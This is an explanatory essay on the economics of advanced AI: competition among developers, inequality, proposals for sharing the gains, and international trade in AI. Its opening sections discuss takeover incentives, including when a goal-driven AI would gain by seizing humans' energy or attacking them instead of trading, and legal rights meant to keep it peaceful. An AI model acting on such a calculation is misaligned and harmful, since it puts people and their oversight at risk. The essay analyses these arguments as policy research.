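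In Armstrong's example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules instead of trading, it could make 500 videos.

Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day and the world lasts only one day. Trading saves the AI enough energy for 50 videos, while seizing the person's energy would give it enough for 50,000. An AI that cared only about videos would therefore gain by trying to seize the energy if it had a better than one in a thousand chance of success, even if failure ended all trade. Armstrong puts the threshold at one in 50,000, but that figure leaves out the lost trade. A failed attempt could also bring punishment, which would make the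 AI more cautious.

Countries are rarely tempted to take by force what they could trade for. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, much of a country's value lies in people and infrastructure that an invasion would damage, and voters may object to invading. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage gives a powerful AI a reason to trade only if something already stops it from taking what it wants. That could be the AI's own values or the prospect of losing more than it gains.

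### Rights that would let AI systems trade

Salib and Goldstein propose to create such a prospect by law. They consider AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Today, such a system is property. Its owner can shut it down or retrain it, and it cannot enforce any bargain. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the resulting conflict with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
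|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. A contract not to attack would not help, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would remain to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for compute, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack, so both have a reason to keep the peace.

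This calculation treats a distant trade as worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that if later trades are valued less, more of them are generally needed. That is true only if the discount from one trade to the next is below 0.06 percent. At 0.1 percent, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, which is less than the value of an attack. Even with a small enough discount, mutual attack is a stable outcome as well as peace, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking.

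Some evidence from human conflicts also links trade to peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could replace the other's labour, and neither could win a conflict with almost no losses.

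Whether each side prefers sharing resources to fighting depends on their relative power. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting and would prefer an equal split. A side that was certain to win without damage could expect everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against an AI this powerful, or one that no longer gained from human labour. To keep AI systems from reaching that point, they would deny those systems the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep their activities private.

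The proposed property rights would also let an AI system keep its earnings, which now go to its owner, and spend them on its own goals. Tabarrok expects AI's gains to support human wages because people will own AI and spend the income from it on one another's work. An AI system with its own money would pay people only for work that served its goals, and it might spend most of its income on more compute.

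## Who would own the gains

The income from AI could go to one developer with a long lead or to many developers with similar models. If models become cheap, much of the income could instead go to people who own something else AI needs.

### One developer or many

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better ones and keeps its main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team also used its own tools to build better ones, but it never became radically more productive, and Engelbart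 lost most of the funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them. If two AI systems see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design. It could then use each improvement to find the next without its rivals benefiting. Hanson replied that commercial developers try hard to follow common standards. If AI systems shared a basic design and improved mainly by accumulating knowledge and small components, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

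Later events support parts of both views. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet today's language models learn much of what they know in roughly that way. Yudkowsky observed that nobody could buy learned content and plug it into a new AI system. Now anyone can download such content in the form of an open-weight model, and most leading language models share one basic design, the transformer. Several developers are closely matched, so the industry so far looks more like the one Hanson expected. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was mainly about what would happen once AI could do its own research.

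Ben Hoffman adds in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that a project can win by isolating itself only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. If a project could double its efficiency in a year by working alone, but in six months by also licensing its rivals' discoveries, it would fall behind by isolating itself.

In Hoffman's model, a project can spend its effort improving its own algorithms or earning money to buy hardware. Its capability depends on S^α × H^β, where S is software and H is hardware. It improves fastest if it spends a share α/(α+β) of its effort on algorithms and the rest on earning money. If software and hardware matter equally, that means half on each, even if hardware gets cheaper or AI's work becomes better paid. A project that aimed only to become more capable would therefore still trade a great deal.

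A project that buys hardware can still pull ahead if it keeps its algorithms secret. Leading developers already sell access to their models, spend much of the revenue on chips and keep many of their best methods secret.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that AI progress needs a single self-improving system. AI research consists of many tasks, and a separate AI service could do each one. The services would improve AI collectively, without any single system rewriting itself. Many companies could supply these services, or one company could own them all. Drexler considers automated research compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so we can't infer from his account of how AI develops who would own it.

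### What concentrates AI development and what spreads it

High fixed costs limit the number of developers. If training a leading model costs $10 billion, and buyers will pay developers a total of $30 billion above the cost of running the models, at most three developers with equal shares can recover their costs. If price competition reduces the $30 billion to $15 billion, only one can. Strong price competition can therefore drive developers out of the market, although investors may cover a developer's losses for years in the hope that it will outlast its rivals.

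A lead can also help a developer stay ahead. The company with the best model can use it for research before anyone else, and having the most customers lets a company learn more from them than its rivals can from theirs. Drexler cites self-driving cars, whose developer can collect experience from millions of miles of driving a day. Hanson adds that the gap between competitors tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices. A developer that discovered something as important as the transformer and kept it secret could gain a long lead.

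Other forces narrow the gap. Hanson's list includes information leaks, shared standards, and companies that own shares in one another or rely on one another for supplies. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and open-weight developers soon catch up.

These forces have so far kept any one developer from dominating. They do less to prevent an industry of three or four companies, because fixed costs can keep newcomers out even when everyone knows how the leading models work. Automated research could also weaken these forces, since a company whose AI systems did the research would have fewer employees who could take its secrets to a rival.

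### Where the income goes when AI is cheap

A household might be willing to pay up to $300 for a legal document that an AI can write with $2 of compute. If many firms offer the service, its price falls to about $2 and the household gains about $298. If chips are so scarce that the same compute could earn $50 elsewhere, the document costs at least $50, and the extra $48 goes to the owner of the chips. If chips are plentiful but electricity is scarce, the $48 goes to the owner of a power station or of land with a grid connection. If only one firm has the data or the licence needed to complete the document, it can charge close to $300 and keep most of the gain.

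Consumers seem to be doing well so far. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether each would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year of consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, about a twelfth as much.

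The valuations behind this average are very uneven. The median user would give up AI for a month for $11.40. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion a year, close to the companies' consumer revenue. About 12 percent of users refused even $500, and they account for about half of the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap each valuation at $500, so the true average could be higher. But people may answer differently when they don't expect to lose anything.

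The comparison with revenue is also weak because the $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion from all customers. Consumers could still be receiving most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the total returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

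An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Consumer surplus is a benefit, but people can't pay rent with it. An AI tool worth $124.50 a month makes up for little of the loss of a job that paid $4,000 a month. If AI greatly reduces what people can earn from work, their living standards will depend on what else they own or receive.

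### Why a larger capital share raises inequality

Capital is much less equally distributed than wages. Suppose the richest tenth of households earn 30 percent of all wages and own 70 percent of all capital. When capital's share of national income is 40 percent, these households receive 46 percent of national income. If capital's share rises to 80 percent, they receive 62 percent, even if nobody saves more or buys more stock.

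The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution in the United States, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to match the one for wealth, at about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

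Inequality could rise further because people own different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly homes. An ordinary house does not help produce chips, robots or energy, so Trammell and Patel expect its owner to gain little from automation. The fastest-growing AI companies may be private, and small investors can rarely buy shares in private companies. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

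In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. When the rich bought more machines, there were too few workers to use them, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. If robots can do the workers' part, this will no longer happen. After 50 years, a fortune that grows by 8 percent a year would then be about 2.5 times as large as one that started equal and grew by 6 percent. Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become exceptionally generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

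Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 percent. People add capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and pay them for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Scarce land or energy could push returns below that level. Rapid AI progress could also slow accumulation by making older equipment obsolete. An investor who wants a 5 percent return must earn $15 a year on every $100 of chips if the chips lose 10 percent of their value each year, and $35 if they lose 30 percent.

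Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent. Workers would still be needed, and Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt them because investors would build fewer machines, which would reduce what each worker could produce and earn.

This is a good answer to the prediction that capital will eventually receive everything, but a weaker one to the concern about inequality. If capital's share stopped at 70 percent, the richest tenth in the example would still receive 58 percent of national income, up from 46 percent. Albrecht's condition for a vanishing labour share can also be met, as it is in Restrepo's model, where compute grows without limit. Albrecht's point about taxes is stronger, but it applies to capital that people have to build. A tax on land would not reduce the amount of land, and a tax only on profits above what investors needed to earn would discourage less investment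 than a tax on all capital income.

### Income, assets or control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing the gains by how much control they give people over capital. The table also includes token taxes and open global investment, which other authors proposed.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax (a charge on AI use) | Nothing directly, but the government gets revenue | Through elections |
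| Universal basic income | Cash | Through elections |
| Universal basic services | Free services, which could include food and housing | Through elections |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by the fund | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | People vote as shareholders, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Ownership of particular machines or buildings | Owners can also shut down what they own |
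| Open global investment | The opportunity to buy shares | Depends on the type of share |

People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it is not obvious why a government should hand out shares instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give several possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might also harm everyone else, for example if the richest owners could use fleets of autonomous drones to gain political power. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, which would narrow the gap in returns that worries Trammell and Patel.

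Shares also have an advantage over taxes because shareholders still receive dividends if a company relocates, while the government it leaves loses tax revenue.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital receives about 55 percent of US income in 2030, and a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up for cognitive workers' losses. A fund that owned a tenth of all capital would receive about 5.5 percent of GDP before paying to replace worn-out equipment. It would have to own about a sixth to cover the whole transfer.

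The fund would also have to acquire that capital. If a government buys shares at a fair price, it gives up as much as it gets, so the effect on inequality depends mainly on whose taxes pay for them. Buying early brings an extra gain only if AI companies turn out to be worth more than investors now expect.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI use through a percentage charge on the tokens that AI providers bill for. At 10 percent, a provider would owe 10 cents for every $1 it billed. Cloud companies would check the token counts, since they run the models and already record how much compute each customer uses. Countries would collect the tax where people use AI rather than where the model runs, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

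Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax could slow innovation, that countries with leading AI companies might block it, and that they have not yet worked out how to tax people who run models on their own hardware. They want to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with machines, but they would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI might pay none of the tax. The tax would also raise little at first. A 10 percent tax on the $14.2 billion that consumers spent worldwide in 2025 would have raised about $1.4 billion.

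In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. Rival countries would then have a reason to protect the companies' property instead of seizing it or racing to build their own AGI. Bostrom considers this the most practical option, partly because the present system is already close to it.

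Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than nationalisation by the United States. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. But both figures are extremely high, and within the United States a national project that worked as Bostrom describes would be more equal. It would give the poorest American the same stake as the richest, while open investment would give nothing to people who cannot afford shares. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

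The plan could also conflict with other remedies, because governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Ordinary taxes could still spread some of the gains, but the promise might rule out a capital tax as heavy as the one Trammell and Patel recommend.

### Profit without control

Owning part of an AI company does not always give the owner a say in how the company behaves. Bostrom illustrates this with three types of share that all receive profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each.

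Anthropic separated profit from control even more sharply in its October 2026 filing to go public, an arrangement Fortune describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a separate company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

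On those matters, the founders would outvote all the other shareholders combined, even if the others were entitled to nearly all the profits. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without giving up any votes. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

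Such a structure could protect a company's safety commitments from shareholders who want faster profits. It also means that the same few people could keep making Anthropic's decisions even if a government gave every citizen shares in the company. Universal basic capital gives people control only if their shares carry enough votes and they can organise to use those votes.

### When states no longer need workers

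All of these remedies depend on governments continuing to act for their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could remove much of their reason to do so. States build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Citizens can also threaten a government's hold on power, for example by voting it out. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, educating people or supporting them through unemployment no longer brings in revenue. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, which would make it harder for people to resist by refusing to cooperate.

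The argument builds on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse was beginning.

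Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth does not determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers believe they face. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, uses its oil fund to pay for public services.

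Trammell and Ho reply that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers. Even if only the rich had taxable income, each might keep paying taxes because the others' taxes would fund a legal system that punished anyone who stopped.

Transfers to the elderly are weaker evidence than they seem. Most retired people used to work, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. Retired people also live among workers who can vote and strike on their behalf. No country has tested whether the transfers would continue if almost nobody's labour were valuable.

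The comparison with oil is also weaker if competition drives the price of AI close to its cost. An oil state can live on the large profits from a resource it controls, but AI companies would then have much smaller profits to tax, and more of the gains would go to consumers. Governments could still depend on taxing what people spend or own. The resource curse is most likely if a few AI companies, or the owners of scarce chips and energy, collect most of the income.

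Drago and Laine propose to keep people economically useful for longer by building AI that assists them instead of replacing them, and to strengthen democratic institutions in the meantime. Giving people shares would help less if the state turned against them, because a government that can stop a basic income can also confiscate property.

This is why Trammell and Ho discuss kill switches, although they admit the idea might sound cartoonish. Owners could withhold capital by turning off their machines, as strikers now withhold labour. But the switches would work only if the state could not disable them. Criminals or foreign governments who gained control of them could also shut down power stations and factories.

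## Trade models and trade data on countries that buy AI

Most governments have no leading AI developer to tax. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, counts 193 countries in this position. They can buy AI from abroad or try to build their own.

### The case for buying

The general argument for buying AI is comparative advantage, and AI's high fixed costs strengthen it. Suppose ten countries each want a leading model, which costs $40 billion a year to develop and keep up to date. (Anthropic now spends at about that rate on compute and infrastructure, though part of that goes to serving customers.) If each country builds its own, they spend $400 billion a year in total. If one developer serves all ten and divides the cost equally, each country pays $4 billion a year plus running costs and has $36 billion left for other things.

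However, the developer may charge more than $4 billion. A country with no other supplier would rather pay $39 billion than spend $40 billion on its own model, so the seller could take most of the saving. Buyers keep more of the saving when several developers sell similar models, as they do now.

Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that "middle powers", roughly countries with advanced economies but no leading AI developer, could not catch up anyway. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent of the United States and China. Even their most ambitious projects would only give them the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier.

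### When support for a home industry can pay

Trade theory allows exceptions to the rule that free trade is best. Goldfarb and Trefler (2018), in *AI and International Trade*, look for them by starting with an economy where the rule holds and adding features of AI one at a time.

The model starts with two industries, search engines and clothing. Scientists can work only on search engines, production workers can work in either industry, and nobody can emigrate. A country with many scientists exports search services. If a government blocks a foreign search engine, as China did with Google, local scientists gain, but production workers and consumers can lose. With no market failure to correct, the government has no simple reason to intervene.

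Profits are a possible reason for a government to favor domestic search companies. If search companies earn more than they need to stay in business, a subsidy or tariff can shift some of that profit from a foreign company to a domestic one, which economists call strategic trade policy. But if new companies can enter freely, they will keep entering until the extra profit is gone, and the subsidy will have paid for too many companies. Companies also lobby for subsidies they don't need, and foreign governments can retaliate, which leaves both countries worse off.

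Economies of scale make the case stronger because they keep newcomers out. Goldfarb and Trefler's main example is data. More data normally brings diminishing returns, since halving the error in a prediction takes four times as much. But a small search engine may see a rare query only two or three times, so a larger one can answer it better, which attracts more users and brings in more data. In such an industry, a Chinese subsidy to the search company Baidu could earn China profits that no newcomer would compete away. Goldfarb and Trefler compare this to Europe's support for Airbus, which helped force McDonnell Douglas out of a market with room for only two makers of large jets. The support may have been worthwhile for European taxpayers, but it has continued for more than four decades.

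Even with economies of scale, a subsidy gives a country an advantage only if the resulting knowledge stays there. In one of the models that Goldfarb and Trefler discuss, a company's output is:

q = Q^α × F(L, K)

F(L, K) is what the company would produce from its labour and capital alone, Q is the output of the industry, and α measures how much companies benefit from one another's activity. Suppose α is 0.2, and a country with 5 percent of the world's AI industry doubles its output. If companies benefit only from others in the same country, Q doubles and their productivity rises by 15 percent. If they benefit from companies everywhere, Q rises by 5 percent and productivity by 1 percent, and foreign rivals gain just as much.

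The evidence on how far knowledge travels is mixed. Goldfarb and Trefler cite a study of memory chips in the 1980s that found the benefits of shared knowledge were entirely international. Another study found that when a leading scientist dies, their associates produce less research, which suggests that some knowledge passes only between people who work closely together. In AI, published papers and open-weight models spread knowledge around the world, but the clustering of researchers in places like Silicon Valley suggests that some of it stays local. Knowledge that a developer keeps secret does not reach other companies, so a country benefits from it mainly by owning or taxing the developer.

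Goldfarb and Trefler think the most important policy is to train many AI scientists, though graduates may emigrate. They suggest copying Singapore, which makes some students repay their loans if they don't work there for a minimum number of years. This advice depends on scientists being the scarce input. If AI did most of the research, compute might matter more, and training people would do less for a country's AI industry.

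### What the trade models project

A country can use AI without building it. *AI Meets Trade*, an OECD and Harvard study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), estimates what countries would gain from using AI. Its model covers 76 economies and 45 sectors.

They first calculate how much AI raises productivity in each sector over ten years. They multiply the average gain on tasks that AI can help with, which they set at 30 percent, by the share of such tasks in the sector and by the increase in the share of companies using AI. If AI can help with half of a sector's tasks and the share of companies using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 6 percent. In a summary of the study, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of companies in the average OECD country used AI intensively in their main business in 2024, ranging from 0.2 percent in Mexico to 7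 percent in Ireland.

They then put these gains into a model of world trade that starts from purchases between countries and sectors in 2019. In the model, prices fall most where AI helps most, in sectors such as finance and IT services, and production and trade adjust.

| How quickly companies adopt AI | Extra growth in income per person in OECD countries (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Slowly, like electricity | 0.03 to 0.4 |
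| At a medium pace, like computers and the internet | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Quickly, like mobile phones | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The slow scenario also assumes less capable AI. At the medium pace, countries are about 1 to 10 percent richer after ten years, with Mexico and Colombia near the bottom of that range and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg near the top.

If a country left AI to others, its imports would get cheaper, but foreign competitors could also undercut its own companies. When Filippucci and colleagues remove AI from one country at a time, the median OECD country therefore gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year. Suppose a country sells $100 million of accounting services abroad and spends the money on imported machinery. If AI lowers the world price of accounting by 10 percent and of machinery by 2 percent, the same exports earn $90 million, which buys about 8 percent less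 machinery. Britain and Israel, which specialise in finance and IT services, would lose about 0.2 points a year in this way, a quarter of their total gain from using AI.

Countries could also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. Learning as strong as past evidence from patents suggests would add little to their gains, while learning about six times as strong would triple Mexico's gain. Filippucci and colleagues chose the higher strength to make AI use in Latin America rise as much as in the slowest EU countries, so the tripling is illustrative rather than an estimate.

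These results are a good argument for using AI but not for building it, because AI raises companies' productivity in the model by the same amount whoever made it. The model also leaves out what AI costs. If a country's income rises by 5 percent but it pays foreign developers 1 percent of its income for AI, its net gain is only 4 percent. Filippucci and colleagues consider the omission reasonable as long as competition between developers keeps AI cheap.

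Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) include AI services in their model and assume that AI makes trade cheaper. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), in *Through the looking glass*, compare four scenarios that differ in how far less-prepared countries catch up. In the best one, AI raises world GDP by 13.2 percent and trade by 35 percent over 15 years. Workers and owners of capital all gain, but capital's share of income rises. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, attribute the rise in trade to lower trade costs, growing trade in AI services, and larger productivity gains in the sectors that trade most. The head of the WTO said, in remarks reported by Nova News, that if poorer countries' digital disadvantage persists, their incomes will rise by only about 8 percent by 2040, compared with 14 percent in richer countries.

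Economists at the International Monetary Fund project smaller gains. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, reports that in their more optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by almost 4 percent over ten years if no country faces restrictions on AI technology. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) conclude that better preparation and access would narrow the gaps between countries but probably not close them.

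All of these models describe gradual productivity gains, not an acceleration in which AI speeds up its own development. The WTO's best case adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth and the IMF's adds about 0.4, while US growth reaches 15 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Slow adoption would also reduce incomes far more in a faster transition. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes a model in which slow adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they could have been.

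### Trade between rival blocs

The gains also depend on trade staying open. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, study what happens if countries increasingly trade and invest within political blocs. This slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of data and technology, and reducing cross-border investment. But "connector" economies, which keep links with several blocs, could do even better than they would without this division, because rival blocs can trade through them instead of directly.

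Connectors have already benefited from such a shift in ordinary investment. According to *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025), direct investment between politically distant blocs fell by 30 percent relative to investment within blocs after early 2022, while investment in connectors kept pace. But countries can't all gain by taking over trade that others have lost. A country that used tariffs to build its own AI industry might find it harder to become a connector. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and "Connector" Countries* reports that countries with higher tariffs tend to have fewer links across political divides, although this is only a correlation.

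### America's imports of AI hardware

Even the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, buys much of its AI hardware abroad. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to identify the product categories in US trade data that are used to build and run AI infrastructure. Between 2023 and 2025, imports of these products grew by 73 percent, to 23 percent of all US imports, while other imports grew by 3 percent. AI-related products therefore accounted for about four fifths of the growth in total imports. Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of US trade in these products.

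The US government exempted many of these products from its tariffs. This probably widened the gap in 2025, when new tariffs held back other imports, but the gap had already opened in early 2024. The exemptions suggest that even a government in favour of tariffs saw an advantage in cheap imported inputs for AI.

Waugh calculates that without the AI boom, the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025. This is simple accounting, so it doesn't include other imports that Americans might have bought with some of the money instead.

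The data cover hardware but not the AI that other countries buy from American developers. Those sales count as trade in services, and Filippucci and colleagues note that official statistics under-report such trade.

### Cut-offs and export controls

An importer of AI depends on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, only days after the models' release (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic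 says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected only two models. If AI adds 5 percent to a company's output, losing access to all AI for 18 days reduces that year's output by about 0.25 percent. The loss would be much larger for a company that no longer employed anyone who could do the work without AI.

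Foreign buyers may also get new models later than American buyers. Leicht reports that Anthropic first released Mythos in April to selected organisations, all in the United States, and that the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand access. By late May, a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model. A later executive order gave the government exclusive access to leading models for up to 30 days before their public release.

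Governments control exports of chips too. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such a control can be worse for the buying country than a tariff it imposes itself. Suppose a country can no longer buy $1 billion of advanced chips and has to spend $2 billion on older ones to get the same computing power. If its own tariff had doubled the price instead, its government would have collected the extra $1 billion. Chip controls also make it harder to fall back on open-weight models, because a country needs chips to run them.

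### Countries that sell office work

Some countries face a different problem, because AI competes with what they export. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes how poor countries have used cheap labour to enter world markets and learn more advanced skills. South Korea began with simple manufactured goods such as textiles, and its GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020.

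Other countries hoped to follow a similar path through office services, where remote workers for foreign companies can earn two to four times as much as in manufacturing. Kenya wants to attract a million outsourced office jobs in five years, and Rwanda has invested in internet infrastructure to attract foreign employers. AI could now do much of this work more cheaply. AI Frontiers cites a forecast that India could lose half a million jobs in outsourced office work over three years. Returning to manufacturing might not solve the problem, because automated factories need more capital and gain less from low wages.

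Filippucci and colleagues are much more optimistic about India. They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1 percentage points a year to income growth in India and China, the largest gains among G20 countries outside the OECD. In their model, Indian service companies use AI to become more productive, lower their prices and sell more abroad. They assume high AI adoption in India and leave out the possibility that foreign customers will use AI to do the work themselves.

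Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian company $10 million a year to process claims. If AI lets the Indian company charge $6 million, it might attract enough new customers to grow. But if the insurer can do the same work with its own AI for $2 million, the Indian company loses the contract. Filippucci and colleagues' model excludes this second case, which is the main loss feared in AI Frontiers. India would still benefit from cheap AI in the rest of its economy, but it would need other exports to pay for its imports.

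### Securing imports or building at home

Leicht accepts that access to foreign AI is unreliable, but proposes that governments secure it by negotiating long-term deals with several developers, both for their own use and to set terms for private companies. Ordinary subscriptions are not enough, because developers often change their prices and the models they offer.

| What the supplier might do | Protection for the importer |
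|---|---|
| Raise prices or offer worse models | Software and data centres that can switch between developers |
| Ration access when compute is scarce | Providers in several countries, and some computing capacity at home |
| Cut off access completely | Secure data centres for national security work, and a weaker model from an allied developer as a fallback |

Rationing is especially hard to guard against because countries can't stockpile AI as they can oil. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have prevented the cut-off in June either, since the order came from the US government. Leicht wants middle powers to gain bargaining power by negotiating together and using their control of other products the AI industry needs. But a technology deal between Britain and the United States, perhaps the closest existing example of what Leicht proposes, has stalled.

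The June order also supports the case for "sovereign AI", which a country develops and controls itself. A domestic developer could keep working when a foreign government blocked access, and its profits and expertise would be more likely to stay in the country. It would not have to match the best models. A country could adapt open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and run them on its own chips for far less than the cost of training a leading model. AI Frontiers reports that an alliance of African countries has set up a $60 billion fund for domestic AI.

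Leicht doubts that open-weight models will stay close to the best ones, because Chinese developers seem to be abandoning open releases. Even a small gap could matter in cyber defence or financial trading, where AI systems compete directly. A domestic developer would probably also depend on imported chips, as American developers do.

Leicht worries more that governments will protect domestic AI developers at other companies' expense. Rules in parts of Europe and East Asia already favour domestic models in government purchasing. If private companies also had to use weaker domestic models, their costs would rise relative to foreign rivals' costs. Suppose domestic AI raises output per worker by 20 percent, while a foreign rival's AI raises it by 30 percent. With equal wages, the domestic company's labour costs per unit would be about 8 percent higher, and it might then ask for protection too.

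South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed successfully abroad. But Leicht points out that such countries were growing faster than the rest of the world. Middle powers today would be protecting their industries while the leading AI economies moved further ahead.

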